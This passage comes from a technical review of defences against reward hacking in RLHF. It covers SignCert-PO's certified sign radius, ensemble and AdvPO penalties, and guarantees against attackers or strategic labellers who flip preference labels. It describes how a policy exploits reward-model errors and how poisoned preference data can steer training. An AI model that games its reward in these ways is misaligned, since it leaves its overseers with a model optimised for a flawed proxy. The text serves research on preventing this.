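Only A can be negative, so its sign decides whether the response becomes more or less likely. (The other responses' contributions also have an effect, because they change the same parameters.)

Ono and colleagues assume that reward hacking often results from wrong signs, but they acknowledge that errors in the size of a score matter too. If the first response above scored 6 instead of 2, the average would rise to 2, and the third response's advantage would fall from 0.2 to −0.8.

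### Deriving the radius

Most reward models end in a linear layer. The earlier layers turn the prompt and response into a list of numbers h, called features, and the score is w·h + b. Subtracting the group average removes b:

Aⱼ = w·(hⱼ − h̄)

where h̄ is the group's average feature list. If the final-layer weights change from w to w + d, the advantage changes by exactly d·(hⱼ − h̄). For a change of length s, this is at most s‖hⱼ − h̄‖, which happens when d points along or against hⱼ − h̄. The sign therefore cannot flip until s reaches

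Δⱼ = |Aⱼ|/‖hⱼ − h̄‖

This is the certified radius. Randomized smoothing applied to the weights gives the same formula, but here nobody needs to draw noisy samples.

SignCert-PO replaces each advantage with the worst value it could take under a change of size s. This is equivalent to multiplying each advantage by a training weight of 1 − s/Δⱼ. The table shows the result for w = (1, 0) and four responses with the scores used above.

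| Features | Advantage | Distance from average features | Radius | Training weight, s = 0.05 | Training weight, s = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| (0, 0) | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| (1.2, 3) | 0.2 | 3.007 | 0.067 | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| (0.8, −3) | −0.2 | 3.007 | 0.067 | 0.25 | −0.50 |

The last two responses have small radii because they differ greatly in the second feature, which has zero weight in the reward model. Changing w to (1, −0.07) would give them scores of 0.99 and 1.01 and reverse their order.

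At s = 0.1, the third and fourth responses have negative training weights. SignCert-PO does not clip negative weights to zero, so the third response's advantage becomes −0.10 and the fourth's becomes 0.10. Training now makes the fourth response more likely and the third less likely, even though the reward model scores the third above average.

A sign that could be wrong can still be likely to be right. In this two-feature example, only about 11% of weight changes of size 0.1 or less would flip the third response's sign. One of the reward models in the experiments has 2,048 features, and in that many dimensions a random change would almost never flip the sign. Advantages near zero also get the strongest reversals. With the same features and s = 0.1, an advantage of 0.001 would become −0.30, and one of −0.001 would become 0.30.

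Ono and colleagues choose s separately for each batch so that a fixed share of responses, between 10% and 50%, has a radius below s, rather than estimating how wrong the weights are. This makes the method independent of the scale of the features. Multiplying every feature by 10 and dividing w by 10 leaves the scores unchanged but makes every radius ten times smaller, and s shrinks by the same factor. The method also reverses the same share of updates however good the reward model is.

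### Results on summaries and instructions

The experiments used two tasks: summarising Reddit posts (TL;DR) and following instructions (AlpacaFarm). The policies were Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. A stronger reference reward model labelled the preference data, and a reward model the same size as the policy learned from those labels. The reference reward model was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model for the two smaller policies and GPT-4.1 Nano for the two larger ones.

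The table shows how often the reference model preferred the policy's response over the one in the dataset. The ensemble method trains three reward models and penalises disagreement between them. BSPO discourages responses that the starting policy is very unlikely to give. AdvPO is described below.

| Task and policy | Before training | Dr.GRPO | Ensemble | BSPO | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
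| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 40.4% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 78.3% | 58.1% | 66.0% |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 50.0% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 63.1% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 31.3% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 43.8% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

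SignCert-PO has the highest win rate in five of the six rows, but only two of those leads, for Pythia 1B on TL;DR and Qwen2.5 1.5B on AlpacaFarm, are clearly larger than the variation between runs. In the sixth row, Qwen2.5 1.5B on TL;DR, its win rate is 12 points below BSPO's and slightly below Dr.GRPO's.

SignCert-PO's largest gain over Dr.GRPO, 39 points for Pythia 1B, comes mostly from avoiding a late collapse. Dr.GRPO's policy reached 55.8% during training before falling to 21.0%, while SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1% and ended at 60.0%. Stopping Dr.GRPO at the right moment would have closed most of the gap, but finding that moment requires the reference model. In comparisons judged by Gemma-3-27B, which was not used in training, SignCert-PO won 43.7%, AdvPO 25.1% and Dr.GRPO 13.3%.

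SignCert-PO also depends on the reference model, because Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings using that model's verdicts on the evaluation prompts. For Pythia 1B, reversing 40% of updates gave the 60.0% win rate in the table, but reversing 10% gave 20.3%, no better than Dr.GRPO. For Qwen2.5 1.5B on the same task, reversing 10% worked best, and larger shares steadily lowered the win rate. A developer without a trusted judge would not know what share to reverse.

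More preference data can provide much of SignCert-PO's benefit. With five times as many labelled pairs, Dr.GRPO reached 63.3% for Pythia 1B. With 20 times as many, the reward model overfitted, and SignCert-PO did worse than Dr.GRPO at all six settings (at most 56.1%, against 64.1%). SignCert-PO does not replace the KL penalty, since both methods collapsed when that penalty was very small.

### What the certificate covers

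The certificate is exact for one group of responses with fixed features. If the final-layer weights change by less than Δⱼ, the advantage keeps its sign, but the certificate does not guarantee that the sign is correct.

Suppose the first response in the example is an empty template that scores well because the first feature is misleading. Its radius is still 1, so training reinforces it at 90% or 95% of full strength. If a true answer and a false one have identical features, no choice of final-layer weights can give them different scores. The radius also doesn't protect against rewording a response, because that changes the features, and it doesn't limit the probability p of an exploit or how much training can raise it.

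Smaller errors can flip an advantage's sign when they also affect the earlier layers. Ono and colleagues prove that the final-layer radius is never smaller than a first-order estimate of the radius for the whole reward model. If the earlier layers contribute three times as much to the advantage's gradient as the final layer does, that estimate is 1/√10, or 32%, of the certified radius. They used the final layer because computing the whole model's gradient for every response took too much memory. The final-layer radius is still useful for ranking, since its rank correlation with how often signs stayed the same under random changes to the whole model was 0.72.

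They also suggest that exploits tend to have unusual features and therefore small radii. This holds in a toy problem they built with such exploits, but the language-model results support it less. The responses with the lowest training weights mainly had small advantages, while their distance from the average features varied little. A version that used only the size of the advantage reached 54.3% for Pythia 1B, achieving 85% of SignCert-PO's gain over Dr.GRPO.

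Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study training with a fixed verifier that accepts or rejects each response, such as a set of tests for code. They prove that no method of this kind can use the training record alone to guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct responses. If the verifier accepts the same responses in two cases, but the correct and incorrect ones among them are swapped, the training record is the same in both. An update that reduces accepted errors in one case therefore reduces correct responses in the other.

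The theorem is about yes/no verifiers, but the argument also applies to SignCert-PO, because its radii don't depend on which responses are actually good. As a remedy, Moya and colleagues propose checking whether some of the accepted responses are actually correct. In their experiments, this reduced accepted errors and increased correct responses.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates an older theorem about the reward itself. If training can reach every small variation of some policy, then any non-trivial reward that is not equivalent to the true one can be hacked, meaning that some change of policy raises that reward and lowers the true one. The theorem does not give the probability that training will find such a change.

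### Ensembles and AdvPO

Comparing the scores of several reward models, called an ensemble, can reveal errors. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposes using the lowest score in the ensemble, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. If three reward models give a response 2.0, 1.8 and 0.5, the first rule uses 0.5. This rule prevents over-optimisation as long as at least one model does not overestimate the true reward, but checking this requires knowing the true reward. If all three models make the same mistake, they agree, so the second rule applies no penalty.

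The penalty version did badly in Ono and colleagues' tests. For Pythia 1B, it won 5.9% of comparisons even with three full-sized reward models, and one of its summaries repeated the word "help" a dozen times.

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) introduces AdvPO, which also considers changes to the final layer but uses the preference data to decide which are plausible. It builds a matrix M from the features of all the training responses and allows any change d with dᵀMd ≤ b². Weights on features that vary a lot in the data can change only a little, while weights on rarely seen features can change more. SignCert-PO limits changes equally in every direction, so it doesn't need the preference data, which developers often lack for someone else's reward model.

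AdvPO then trains against the single worst set of weights for the policy as a whole. If the policy's average features differ from those of a set of reference responses by g, the penalty is b√(gᵀM⁻¹g). Suppose b = 1 and M has 10,000 and 100 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A shift of 3 in the first feature gives a penalty of 0.03, and the same shift in the second, less familiar feature gives 0.3.

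Zhang, Ton and colleagues prove that one shared worst case is less pessimistic than penalising each response separately. Ono and colleagues reply that a shared penalty cannot separate reliable responses from unreliable ones. The four-response example shows both points. The worst change for the first two responses lowers the first weight, while the worst change for the last two mainly lowers the second. No single change of size 0.1 can do both in full, so SignCert-PO allows for a combination of changes that its own assumption rules out.

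AdvPO's confidence region comes from a theorem about infinitely wide networks, but the method omits an extra constant in the theorem's error bound. In tests with 7-billion-parameter models, AdvPO's summaries beat those from ordinary training (PPO) 75% to 18%, with the rest tied. The result was 55% to 39% when PPO also used the reference responses, so these accounted for much of the gain. Ono and colleagues wrote their own version of AdvPO for their comparison because they found no public code.

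### Guarantees against corrupted preference data

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) limits the damage from false preference labels, which none of these earlier methods does. It covers direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The policies are log-linear, meaning that a response's log-probability is a linear function of fixed features, apart from a normalising constant.

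For such a policy, flipping a pair's label changes its gradient by exactly βv, where v is the difference between the two responses' features and β is the strength of the KL penalty. This effect doesn't depend on the current policy, so the defence can compute it before training. If an attacker flips at most K of N labels, the defence removes the K pairs whose flips would have the largest effect. The attacker may have flipped some of the remaining pairs, but those flips can shift the average gradient by at most Kδ/(N − K), where δ is the largest effect among the remaining pairs. For 90 flips among 100,000 pairs and δ = 0.5, this is 0.00045. A second term accounts for the loss of removed pairs whose labels weren't flipped.

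To bound the change in the policy, Yang and colleagues divide the gradient bound by the curvature of the loss, which can be tiny. Their main experiment had 384 features, β = 1 and 30% of the labels flipped. With those values, the curvature is at most δ²/1,536 and δ is at most 2, so the guaranteed limit on the KL divergence is at least about 300,000 nats. In a test where the attacker flipped exactly the pairs that the defence removes, the measured divergence from a policy trained on clean data was 0.018, compared with 0.155 for ordinary DPO. The defence works far better than its guarantee, which does not hold if the attacker flips more than K labels.

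Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, compute an upper limit on the long-run average loss that any attacker who watches the training and adapts can cause. They assume that each new data point is corrupted with a fixed probability. They apply their method to a reward model that is a linear function of features from a frozen language model, and leave deep networks to future work.

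Other guarantees describe how the damage grows with the amount of corruption. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) proves a bound on total lost reward, again for linear rewards, with a penalty proportional to the number of flipped labels. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) reports that the error of earlier single-agent methods grows with the square root of the corrupted share when the data cover fewer policies. In that case, cutting corruption by a factor of 100 improves the bound by only a factor of 10.

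A limit on the number of bad labels can be hard to justify when one person supplies many labels. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that a single labeller who misreports strategically can make one existing method produce an almost arbitrarily bad policy.

### Bounds on the result of training

Two guarantees apply to the selected or trained responses. *Privacy Without Regret* bounds the average amount by which a reward model overrates the response chosen by a private version of best-of-n. As the number of drawn responses grows, this average approaches σ_R²/σ, where σ_R is the standard deviation of the reward model's errors and a larger σ means weaker selection. With σ_R = 0.5 and σ = 1, the limit is 0.25 points. This result assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution under the starting policy, so it excludes the rare, very large errors that do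 the most damage.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) trains a candidate policy on one part of the data and uses the rest to compute an upper bound on the policy's expected harmfulness, at a chosen confidence level. If the bound is too high, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a policy. The guarantee covers only average harmfulness, which a rare but serious failure may hardly change.
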